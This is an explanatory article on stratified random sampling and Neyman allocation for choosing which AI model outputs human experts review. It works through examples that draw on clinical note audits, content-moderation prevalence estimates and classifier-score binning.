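# Stratified sampling by risk category for expert review of AI model outputs

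## What is stratified review, and why not sample at random?

Stratified review is a method for choosing which of an AI model's outputs human experts should read. The people running the review first sort all the outputs into groups using information they already have, such as each output's topic or a score from an automatic classifier. Experts then read a random sample from every group, often a much larger share of one group than of another. The people running the review weight the experts' findings to produce an estimate for all the outputs, most of which nobody read. Survey statisticians developed the method in the 1920s and 1930s for censuses and social surveys, and it applies to AI models with little change.

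A model in wide use produces far more outputs than qualified people can read, and most of those outputs are fine, so experts who read at random spend nearly all their time confirming that nothing went wrong. Stratified review can do better because the operator usually knows something about every output in advance. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) describe an evaluator who typically has a large pool of items, knows the class, domain or confidence level of each one, and must pay for every expert judgment.

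The advance knowledge can be useful even if it is crude. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for chatbot replies that might contribute to psychological harm, such as those in which the model claims to be conscious. A simple statistical classifier scored every reply, and only high-scoring replies went to a slower, more expensive language model for judgment. On WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, this first pass cut calls to the expensive model by 97.1%. Classifier scores are often used for sorting because they cost almost nothing per output.

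### What expert review costs

Expert review takes time, and it can be hard to get experts to do even a small amount of it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The hospital asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, on top of reading the note. Despite repeated reminders, most physicians rated fewer than 20, and only 356 notes, or 4.7% of the total, were reviewed.

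Of those 356 notes, 19 contained a significant error, which the physician rated 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The hospital's physicians found about one serious error for every 19 notes they read, which is a high failure rate.

The pilot doesn't support applying its 5.3% rate to all 7,545 notes to estimate about 400 serious errors. The physicians were volunteers, they rated notes from their own visits on two selected days, and the number of notes each one rated had little to do with how many the scribe wrote for them. Some had 10 notes over the two months and one had 809, yet half of the physicians rated 11 or fewer. Taylor acknowledges that the choice of participants and their uneven response could have biased the results. These problems matter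 much less for learning what kinds of mistakes the scribe makes, which was the pilot's main purpose.

### The basic terms

A *failure* here is an output that an expert, applying a written standard, would judge harmful or wrong. The standard is part of the definition because a failure rate means little without it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes, using a panel of AI models to verify candidate errors and clinicians to check samples of the panel's work. On a subset of the notes, replacing a strict review instruction with a lenient one, with the same model and evidence, raised the share of candidate errors that passed verification from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure.

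The *population* is every output the review is meant to describe, such as all the replies a model gave in October. The *failure rate* is the share of those outputs that are failures. Content moderators call it prevalence.

The *unit of review* is what an expert reads and judges in one go, which could be a single response, a whole conversation, or everything one user saw in a week. The choice of unit affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages in the same traffic did. Such cases are so rare that a random draw of 10,000 messages would contain one on average, and the model may well have answered it properly. A larger unit takes longer to read, but some problems are visible only at that scale.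 Akpinar and colleagues point out that a long run of affectionate replies may be harmful even if a single one is harmless.

Before sampling, the reviewers sort the population of outputs into groups called *strata*, with each output in exactly one stratum. The *review budget* is the number of expert reviews available, and a stratum's *quota* is its part of that budget. The reviewers then sample at random within each stratum, so every output in it has the same chance of selection.

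The *sampling weight* of a reviewed output is the number of outputs it represents, which equals one divided by its chance of being reviewed. Suppose the hospital had treated each physician's notes as a stratum and drawn 11 at random from each. A reviewed note would have a weight of about 74 if it came from the physician with 809 notes, and 4 if it came from a physician with 44. A plain average over all the reviewed notes ignores these weights, so it counts every physician equally, regardless of how often they used the scribe.

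### Three ways to spend a thousand reviews

Suppose a model has produced 100,000 outputs and there is money for 1,000 expert reviews. Stratum A is the 1,000 outputs that a classifier has flagged. Stratum B is 9,000 unflagged outputs that concern a sensitive domain such as medicine. Stratum C is the remaining 90,000. The table gives the true failure rates, which nobody would know in practice, and what a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain on average.

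| Stratum | Outputs | Failure rate | Failures | Reviews under simple random sampling | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagged by a classifier | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| B: unflagged, sensitive domain | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 90 | 1.8 |
| C: the rest | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 900 | 0.9 |
| All outputs | 100,000 | 0.47% | 470 | 1,000 | 4.7 |

*Simple random sampling* ignores the strata and gives each of the 100,000 outputs the same 1-in-100 chance of selection. It needs no advance knowledge, and the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the population. But experts would read 900 outputs from stratum C to find about one failure there, and they would find only about five in the whole sample. Five failures are few to learn from, and the count would vary widely between samples. In roughly nine draws out of ten it would fall between two and eight,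 giving an estimated failure rate between 0.2% and 0.8%. If the developer shipped a fix that cut failures in half, they could easily miss the improvement in the next sample.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure how often Pinterest users see posts that break the platform's rules. They rejected naive random sampling because it can yield too few violations for stable daily estimates. Akpinar and colleagues had a similar reason for not drawing a uniform random sample when a human annotator checked their labels. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, even though they had written their prompts to provoke the behaviors they were studying.

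*Reviewing only what is flagged* uses all 1,000 reviews on stratum A. The experts find 200 failures, more than forty times as many as with the simple random sample, which is excellent for a team that wants bad outputs to fix. But they miss the 270 failures in B and C, 57% of the total, and the results give no sign of them, because the experts would find the same 200 whether stratum C held 90 failures or 9,000. Akpinar and colleagues report the same limit in their own work. When they tried their detectors on outside conversations, they annotated only the replies that the detectors had flagged, so, they write, they could not estimate the overall rate of the behaviors or the share of cases that the detectors had caught.

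User complaints are another kind of flag, and they have the same weakness. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms and that some don't report content they went looking for. On Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

*Stratified random sampling* uses the flag without relying on it completely. Suppose the quotas are 200 reviews for A, 300 for B and 500 for C, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. An output then has a 1-in-5 chance of review in A, 1-in-30 in B and 1-in-180 in C. On average the experts find 40 failures in A, 6 in B and half a failure in C, or about 46 altogether. Multiplying these averages by the sampling weights of 5, 30 and 180 gives the true totals of 200 failures in A, 180 in B and 90 in C. Any single draw will differ somewhat from these averages, and each failure found in C will add 180 to the estimate.

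The weights are easy to forget. A manager who sees 46 failures in 1,000 reviews may well report a failure rate of 4.6%, which is ten times the true rate because the sample deliberately over-represents suspicious outputs.

In this design, as in the system Dobi and colleagues built, a classifier's risk score raises or lowers an output's chance of selection but never reduces it to zero, and the score never counts as a label. If the score becomes less accurate, their estimates tend to become less precise, but the weighting still protects them from bias. Reviewing only flagged outputs offers no such protection, because the outputs the classifier misses are never reviewed.

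### Why the draw has to be random

Instead of selecting at random within a stratum, a knowledgeable reviewer might hope to do better by hand-picking conversations that mirror the whole in language, length and topic. Statisticians call this purposive selection, and for a time they considered it as respectable as random sampling. Brewer (2014) recounts in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* that the International Statistical Institute endorsed sampling in 1925 and left the choice between the two methods to the investigator.

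The Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman turned opinion against purposive selection with *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). He examined a sample that the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had taken from the 1921 Italian census. The original census sheets were about to be destroyed, and they wanted to keep a portion that would represent the whole country. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts that together matched the national averages for seven characteristics. The sample's averages for other characteristics often matched poorly, and the spread of values matched even less well, including for the original seven.

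The Italian case is imperfect evidence against hand-picking, because twenty-nine very large districts make a small sample however they are selected. Brewer calls that part of the criticism incontrovertible. Neyman's general argument doesn't depend on the Italian case. With random selection, a statistician can calculate how often an estimate will miss by more than a given margin, whatever the population looks like. The accuracy of a hand-picked sample depends on how the matched characteristics relate to the one under study, and testing that relation would take the kind of extensive inquiry that the sample was supposed to avoid. A hand-picked sample may still turn out very accurate, but Neyman attributed such successes to the investigator's intuition and "good luck", and concluded that stratified random sampling was the only method he could advise for general use.

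Arthur Bowley, who had pioneered sampling in Britain, objected at the meeting. He asked whether Neyman's new confidence intervals were "a confidence trick", because they do not give the chance that the true value lies inside the particular interval calculated. He was right about that. The guarantee is that, over many random samples, a known share of the intervals will contain the true value. Statisticians reopened the larger dispute in the 1970s, and Brewer thinks that inference from models of the population is useful alongside random selection. For AI outputs, Neyman's case for random selection looks stronger. A reviewer who hand-picks conversations by language and topic assumes that failures vary with language and topic, but the review is supposed to discover where failures occur.

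Neyman also dropped the earlier requirement that random sampling give every unit the same chance of selection, according to *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011). Without that change, reviewers could not justify reading one in five of the flagged outputs and one in 180 of the rest. The same 1934 paper also gives a rule for dividing a sample among strata by their size and internal variability.

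### Finding failures and measuring their rate

People commission expert reviews for two purposes. One is to find individual failures, so that they can correct a clinical note before it does damage or see what went wrong in a conversation. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) treats review this way, as a means of reducing people's exposure to wrong answers under a fixed budget. On that view, the value of reviewing an output also depends on the harm at stake, the cost of the review and the chance of doing something about the error, so the output most likely to be wrong is not always the one most worth reading.

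At other times they want a number, such as this month's failure rate or the difference between two versions of a model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also contrasts methods that select test cases to estimate a model's performance efficiently with its own aim of deciding which prompts to run again because an initial evaluation may have missed a failure.

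These purposes call for different ways of allocating the same review budget. In the invented example, a team that only wanted to find failures would send all 1,000 reviews to stratum A. A team that wanted to estimate the failure rate would send many of them to stratum C, even though it would expect to find almost no failures there.

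## How should outputs be divided into strata?

The people running a review can divide outputs into strata by any fact they know about every output before review begins, but not by facts that experts learn only by reading the outputs. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, for example, reviewers graded each chatbot answer by the harm it could do if someone followed it without a specialist's correction. The people running a review can't use such a grade to choose which answers experts read, because someone has to read an answer to grade it.

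Good strata also differ in their failure rates. If failures were equally common in every stratum, stratifying would make the estimate no more precise than simple random sampling would. The main candidates for defining strata are the harm domain, the user's context and a classifier score.

### Harm domain

The harm domain is the kind of damage an output could do, such as encouraging self-harm or giving bad medical advice. Users don't label their conversations this way, so an automatic classifier usually has to. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons with a published list of twelve hazards:

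- child sexual exploitation
- sex-related crimes
- violent crimes
- nonviolent crimes
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- defamation
- privacy
- intellectual property
- sexual content
- specialized advice (on health, law, finance or elections)

MLCommons wrote the list for testing models with prompts that try to provoke bad answers. In ordinary traffic, most outputs involve none of the twelve hazards, so they need their own stratum. Some involve two, as when a user asks what dose of a prescription drug is fatal, and a rule has to assign each of these to a single stratum, perhaps the one with the more severe harm. The benchmark also covers only single exchanges, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out hazards that emerge over a long dialogue. If the unit of review is a whole conversation, the sampling plan also needs a rule for labeling conversations that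 change subject.

Sorting outputs by harm domain makes it easy to send medical ones to doctors and legal ones to lawyers, and it guarantees some reviews for each domain. But it may not make the estimate of the overall failure rate much more precise. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026) describes tests in which a program clustered texts by meaning, then sampled from each cluster to estimate how many texts a language model would put in each category. This worked better than random sampling on BBC news articles but only about as well on a movie dataset, apparently because the clusters there didn't match the categories. Sorting by harm domain will likewise add little precision if the model fails about equally often in every domain.

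Twelve domains can also be too many. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the AILuminate hazards into seven categories so that each has enough examples to train a classifier. Reviewers can similarly merge rare domains so that each stratum has enough outputs to review. If they combine whole categories, they can still compare their results with the published standard, though in less detail.

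### User context

Context means who is using the model and for what. The operator's logs show which product an output came from, and software can detect the language. The professional setting is obvious when a hospital has its own version of a model, but usually unknown for a general chatbot.

The same output may be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another, because the consequences of an error depend on the setting. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* sorts tasks into three tiers according to the harm an error could cause, whether doctors could reverse the resulting decision, and how much human judgment the task requires. Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues (2026) published a broader framework in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, with four tiers for clinical uses of language models.

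| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Explaining asthma to patients, scheduling appointments | Staff sign off on content before it goes out |
| Moderate | Summarizing medical records, drafting referrals | A clinician confirms each output before it enters care |
| High | Recommending treatments, writing discharge summaries | Formal clinical validation and continuous monitoring |
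| Critical | Diagnosing or prescribing autonomously | No routine use without regulatory approval and safety trials |

A hospital could use these tiers as strata, since it knows what it uses each system for. But the tiers rank uses by how bad an error could be, not how often errors occur, and a tool for writing discharge summaries may well make fewer errors than one for scheduling. The severity of possible errors is a good reason to guarantee reviews of high-risk uses, but stratifying by tier makes the estimate of the overall failure rate more precise only if failure rates differ between tiers.

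Age group is harder to know. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, to give them extra protections. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the signals, including how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and the age the user stated. Such predictions could also define strata, but they are sometimes wrong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction may also move an account from the adult version to the teen one. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the European Union would get the feature some weeks later than elsewhere because of regional requirements.

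Wrong age predictions, like inaccurate classifier scores, don't bias the overall failure rate, but they do change what the failure rate for a single stratum measures. The rate for "teenagers" is the rate for accounts the system predicts belong to teenagers, so it leaves out teenagers the system classifies as adults. The operator should store the prediction that applied when the model produced the output. Otherwise, when an account's predicted age group changes, its old outputs will move to the new stratum.

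User context raises more privacy problems than the other variables. Sorting by age or workplace requires the operator to hold that information, or guesses about it, for every user, including the great majority whose conversations no expert will read. Correcting the guesses can require more personal data. For example, adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video. Combining several details also creates small strata, and an expert who knows that a conversation came from a Welsh-speaking teenager at a particular school might identify the user. Broad groups reduce this risk, as does hiding the stratum from the expert, who rarely needs it to judge the output.

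### Classifier score

To use a classifier score, the operator must run a model over every output before sampling. The score could come from a detector of harmful text, an automatic judge or a measure of the model's uncertainty. It should separate failures better than topic or age does, because it is meant to predict them.

The score used to form strata can be as simple as the model's own label. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, had three language models label how relevant documents were to search queries. They wanted to estimate the average difference between these labels and human ones without having people check every label. The best single predictor of which labels were wrong was the label itself, because the models made more mistakes with some labels than with others. It predicted errors better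 than the probability the model gave the label. Stratifying by label alone reduced the human judgments needed for a fixed margin of error by between 12% and 76%, depending on the model and the document collection. When they also used the probability, the largest reduction was 86%, from 824 judgments to 115. A moderation team whose classifier gives only a category, without a numerical score, may therefore already have a useful way to form strata.

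The same strata worked badly when Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. On one of the three collections, stratified sampling always needed more judgments than random sampling, in the worst case 3,025 against 1,298. They attribute this to the combination of very uneven strata, one of which held over 85% of the documents, and a formula for kappa that needs a good number of judgments from every stratum. Strata therefore have to suit the statistic the reviewers plan to report.

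If no classifier exists for a failure, outputs may instead be stratified by how much a model's repeated answers disagree. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a large model answers test questions correctly. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. A question has a *semantic entropy* of zero if all ten answers agree, and its entropy is higher the more evenly the answers split. They then divided the questions into strata by entropy. The method needs no training and no access to the large model's internal workings. However, they tested it only on questions with checkable answers, and it would miss a failure that the small model repeats in all ten answers.

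Classifier scores are useful for stratification only to the extent that they track the experts' verdicts, and the classifier may give low scores to kinds of failure absent from its training data. If engineers update the classifier halfway through the month, a score of 0.6 may also mean something different before and after the update. The simplest remedy is to rescore the whole pool with one version before drawing the sample.

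### How much strata improve an estimate

The benefit of stratification has an exact formula. Let *n* be the number of reviews, *p* the overall failure rate, *W*ₕ the share of all outputs that belong to stratum *h*, and *p*ₕ the failure rate in that stratum. With simple random sampling, the variance of the estimated failure rate (the square of its standard error) is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, ignoring a small correction for sampling from a finite pool. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) has two parts:

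*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *W*ₕ *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²

The first sum is the variation among outputs within the same stratum. The second is the variation between strata. Proportional allocation, which gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size, removes the second part, because the sample then always contains the right share of each stratum. It therefore lowers the variance by

(1/*n*) Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²

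Good strata should therefore have failure rates far from the overall rate, and the strata that differ should not be too small. Since the formula can't give a negative number, proportional stratification never does worse than random sampling, apart from small effects of rounding the quotas.

In the example of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are flagged (A), 9,000 are in a sensitive domain (B) and the other 90,000 are in neither group (C). The two parts are as follows.

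| Stratum | Share of outputs | Failure rate | Variation between strata | Variation within the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.00038 | 0.00160 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.020 | 0.00002 | 0.00176 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00090 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.0047 | 0.00041 | 0.00426 |

Proportional stratification removes 0.00041 out of 0.00468, or about 9% of the variance. That is worth having, since a random sample would need nearly 1,100 reviews to match 1,000 stratified ones. But the reduction is small even though failures are 200 times as common in A as in C, because failures are so rare that most of the variation lies within the strata. Even in A, four outputs in five are fine, and the flag doesn't distinguish them from the failures. If the classifier were good enough to put 400 of the 470 failures among its 1,000 flagged outputs, the reduction would be about a third. The larger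 gains for rare failures come from reviewing some strata at a higher rate than others.

Stratification has saved much more in some experiments and nothing in others. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on a wide range of datasets. They sorted the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that the classifier was right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, stratification needed about a tenth as many human labels as random sampling for the same precision. On Stanford Cars, it needed about a fifth. It saved nothing on DMLab Frames, which contains scenes from a simulated environment, because the predictions were similar for images the classifier got right and images it got wrong.

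Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether such gains come from the scores. They used three datasets of human comparisons between chatbot answers and measured mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. The error was 7% to 62% higher without score strata than with ten score bins per group. The advantage of binning nearly disappeared when they randomly shuffled the scores among the outputs and rebuilt the bins.

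These savings are a poor guide to what a safety team should expect. The experiments estimated things like classification accuracy or which of two answers people preferred, where both outcomes are usually common. A score can explain much of the variation in a preference that splits evenly, but this is much harder for a failure that occurs in one output out of 200.

### Cutting a score into bins

A classifier score usually runs continuously from 0 to 1, so someone has to choose the boundaries between strata. The simplest method is to rank the outputs by score and divide them into bins of equal size. This works badly when failures are concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Ten equal bins of the 100,000 outputs would put the 1,000 flagged outputs in the same bin as 9,000 others.

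Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published a better rule for lopsided scores in 1959. The reviewer divides the score range into many narrow intervals of equal width, counts the outputs in each and takes the square root of each count. The reviewer then adds up the square roots from the lowest interval to the highest and places the cuts where the running total passes equal fractions of the final sum. An invented distribution with only five intervals shows the steps.

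| Score | Outputs | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 72,900 | 270 | 270 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 19,600 | 140 | 410 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4,900 | 70 | 480 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2,500 | 50 | 530 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 10 | 540 |

For three strata, the running total should reach about 180 at the first cut and 360 at the second. The nearest available values are 270 and 410, so the cuts fall at scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the strata contain 72,900, 19,600 and 7,500 outputs. Narrower intervals would bring the cuts closer to their targets. Three strata with equal numbers of outputs would have put both cuts below 0.2, with every output scoring above 0.2 in the same stratum. Dalenius and Hodges intended their rule for quotas that depend on each stratum's variability as well as its size. The rule uses the spread of the scores, which may not match the spread of failures.

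A third method is *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm. On a single score, it looks for the cuts that minimize the total squared distance between each output's score and the average of its bin. Fogliato and colleagues prove that if the score is each output's true probability of failure, the best k-means solution also gives the lowest expected variance under proportional allocation. This is because tighter bins leave more of the variation between bins, and proportional allocation removes that variation. In their tests, strata based on predicted performance also generally did better than strata based on what the images looked like, which supports using a risk score over topic clusters when both are available.

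The choice of method may not matter much in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared four methods on a test of academic knowledge, each with five strata. The error was 86.1% of random sampling's with equal-width bins, 84.8% with k-means, 84.7% with equal-size bins and 83.7% with their own scheme, which put all the questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divided the rest into equal-size bins. The ranking changed with the number of labels, and at 400 labels their scheme was the worst of the four. These figures also include a benefit from unequal quotas. With proportional quotas, their strata reduced the error by only about 9%.

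### How many strata?

Reviewers often want to use domain and score together, which they can do by binning scores separately within each domain. This gives every domain its own estimate and allows for a classifier that works better on some subjects than on others. A score of 0.6, for example, may not mean the same for medical advice as for hate speech. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates the benefit of sampling two strata at different rates when an automatic judge is reliable in only one. If the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other, separate rates reduce the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%.

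Each added variable multiplies the number of strata, which leaves fewer reviews for each one. Twelve domains with ten score bins each make 120 strata, and splitting those by three languages makes 360. A budget of 1,000 reviews would then allow an average of fewer than three per stratum.

Liu, Zou and colleagues ran into this problem with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers that has four groups of tasks. Ten score bins per group made 40 strata. With 100 labels and a minimum of two per stratum, 30 of the 40 strata got only two. Five bins per group did slightly better, reducing the error to 62.3% of its level without score bins, compared with 64.0% for ten. Two bins per group had already reduced it to 69.7%, so most of the benefit came from splitting each group in two.

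The best number of bins depends on how many reviews each stratum gets, so ten can sometimes work well. In the same study, the team estimated how often each of 19 question-answering systems gave answers supported by the evidence it cited. Each system's answers formed a single group, so ten bins meant only ten strata. With 50 labels per system, ten bins did better than five for all 19 systems. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that a middle number of strata worked best, with an average error of 83.7% of random sampling's for five strata, compared with 88.5% for two and 85.5% for eight.

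Fogliato and colleagues advised that more strata would probably increase precision. Their analysis assumed large strata and proportional quotas, in which case splitting a stratum can't raise the variance of the estimate. With a small budget, the quotas can't stay proportional. A stratum whose proportional share is half a review must get at least one, or its outputs can't be selected, and it needs two before anyone can estimate the variation within it. The extra reviews are taken from larger strata, where they would be more useful. Even two reviews estimate that variation very poorly. In a stratum with a 2% failure rate, both reviews would find no failure 96% of the time, and the stratum would appear to have none.

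A team can sensibly start with a few score bins, perhaps five, and separate only the domains that need their own estimate or experts. Large domains can have several bins and small ones just one. Even then, not every stratum will be informative. With four merged domains and five bins in each, 1,000 reviews would average 50 per stratum. In a stratum where one output in 1,000 is a failure, 50 reviews would find no failures 95% of the time.

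## How should the review budget be split?

The reviewers have to set a quota for each stratum. *Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. It assigns reviews to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of outcomes within it. In the example of 100,000 outputs, most of the reviews go to the stratum where failures are rarest. Other goals, such as estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of harm, lead to different quotas.

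### Deriving the rule

The stratified estimate adds up the strata's sampled failure rates, each multiplied by *W*ₕ, the stratum's share of all outputs. Because the reviewers sample each stratum separately, the errors are independent and their variances add. Let *N*ₕ be the number of outputs in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ its quota and *S*ₕ the standard deviation of outcomes within it. The variance of the estimate is then

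Σ *W*ₕ² (*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ)(1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ)

The last factor corrects for sampling from a finite pool. It reaches zero when experts read the whole stratum, because no sampling error remains. When each output either passes or fails, *S*ₕ is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the stratum's failure rate. *S*ₕ is largest, at 0.5, when half the outputs fail.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two sums:

Σ *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ − (1/*N*) Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ²

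The quotas appear only in the first sum, so the task is to make that sum as small as possible with a fixed total of *n* reviews. Adding reviews to a stratum lowers the sum at a rate of *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ² per review. As long as this rate differs between two strata, moving a review to the one with the higher rate reduces the variance at no cost. No such move helps once the rate is the same everywhere, which means that *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/*n*ₕ is the same everywhere. Since *W*ₕ is just *N*ₕ divided by the total number of outputs, the best quotas are

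*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ₖ*S*ₖ

Neyman's 1934 proof uses no calculus. He rewrote the variance as three sums, only one of which depends on how the reviewers divide the total. That sum consists of squares, so it can't be negative, and it equals zero only for these quotas. The rule is named after him, but Wright (2014) notes in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* that Alexander Tschuprow had published it more than ten years earlier, as a special case of a more general problem.

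### The example with 1,000 reviews

The first table shows the quotas for the running example, calculated from the true failure rates. In practice, the reviewers would have to estimate these rates, for instance from a pilot (a small first round of reviews).

| Stratum | Outputs (*N*ₕ) | Failure rate | *S*ₕ | *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ | Neyman quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagged | 1,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 400 | 89 |
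| B: unflagged, sensitive domain | 9,000 | 2% | 0.140 | 1,260 | 280 |
| C: the rest | 90,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 | 2,845 | 631 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.47% | | 4,505 | 1,000 |

The next table compares these quotas with three simpler designs. The standard errors leave out the finite-pool correction, which would lower them by about 1% at most.

| Design | Reviews in A, B, C | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found on average |
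|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 10, 90, 900 on average | 0.22 | 5 |
| Proportional quotas | 10, 90, 900 | 0.21 | 5 |
| Equal quotas | 333 each | 0.17 | 74 |
| Neyman quotas | 89, 280, 631 | 0.14 | 24 |

A simple random sample would need about 2,300 reviews to match the precision of 1,000 reviews split by Neyman quotas. The Neyman estimate is still rough, because its standard error of 0.14 percentage points is 30% of the failure rate. With equal quotas, reviewers find three times as many failures as with Neyman quotas, but they measure the failure rate less precisely.

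### Why the safest stratum gets the most reviews

Stratum C gets 631 reviews, even though experts will probably find one failure or none, because it is huge and its standard deviation is not as small as its failure rate suggests. When failures are rare, the standard deviation *S*ₕ is close to the square root of the failure rate. Failures are 200 times rarer in C than in A, but the standard deviation is only about 13 times smaller. Since C has 90 times as many outputs as A, it gets about seven times as many reviews.

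The extra reviews in C reduce how much each failure found there changes the estimate. With 631 reviews, each failure found represents 143 failures in the population. The true number in C is 90, but a sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero and a sample with two gives an estimate of 285. This sampling variation accounts for 63% of the variance that remains under Neyman allocation.

Neyman allocation still samples the risky strata at a much higher rate. An output's chance of review is 1 in 11 in A, 1 in 32 in B and 1 in 143 in C. Compared with proportional quotas, Neyman allocation moves 269 reviews out of C, 190 to B and 79 to A. Under proportional quotas, A gets only ten reviews and contributes 38% of the variance, although it holds just 1% of the outputs.

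### When Neyman allocation barely helps

The same rewriting of the variance shows how much Neyman quotas improve on proportional ones. If *S̄* is the average of the *S*ₕ, weighted by the size of each stratum, they lower the variance by

(1/*n*) Σ *W*ₕ(*S*ₕ − *S̄*)²

The gain therefore depends on how much the standard deviations differ. In the running example the largest is 13 times the smallest, and Neyman quotas cut the variance by more than half.

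In an audit simulation from October 2026, they gained almost nothing. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The model had given a probability, from 1 to 100, that each answer was correct. Choi and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal-width bands of stated confidence, merging neighboring bands until each stratum had at least 25 answers. Treating the correctness of every answer as unknown, they then simulated auditing a sample, and repeated this 5,000 times for each way of setting quotas.

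GPT-5.5 actually answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate (root mean squared error) was 4.56 percentage points under equal quotas, 2.46 under proportional quotas and 2.41 under Neyman quotas. By the standard formula, simple random sampling would have an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional quotas were therefore more accurate than simple random sampling, and equal quotas were much less accurate.

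Equal quotas did badly because most of the answers fell into a few high-confidence strata, which got too few labels, while sparse strata got far more than their small effect on the total justified. Proportional quotas fix this without knowing the error rates. Neyman quotas could add little more because wrong answers were common. For any failure rate between 10% and 90%, *S*ₕ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the *N*ₕ*S*ₕ in the formula depends almost entirely on *N*ₕ. The 2.41 is also a best case, because Choi and colleagues calculated the Neyman quotas from the true accuracy in each stratum, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

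An experiment by Morikawa and colleagues falls between these two cases. They sorted the test comments for a classifier of online comments into five equal-sized strata by the classifier's confidence. The classifier got 31.2% of the comments wrong in the least confident stratum and 2.1% in the most confident, so the standard deviation was about three times as high in the least confident stratum. Because the strata were the same size, equal and proportional quotas were identical. These quotas gave a mean squared error between 1% and 21% higher than Neyman quotas based on the true variances, depending on the budget.

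The situation of a safety team looking for rare failures is more likely to resemble the running example than the MMLU-Pro audit, but only if the team's classifier separates outputs well. If failures are about equally rare in every stratum, the standard deviations are similar and proportional quotas are already close to optimal.

Equal quotas sometimes work better than proportional ones. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. He puts the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in another. Taking 12 from each gives a standard error of 1,044 (in thousands of people), compared with 1,372 for proportional quotas and 2,365 for simple random sampling. The large cities vary so much more in size that Neyman's formula gives quotas of 12.2 and 11.8, almost an equal split.

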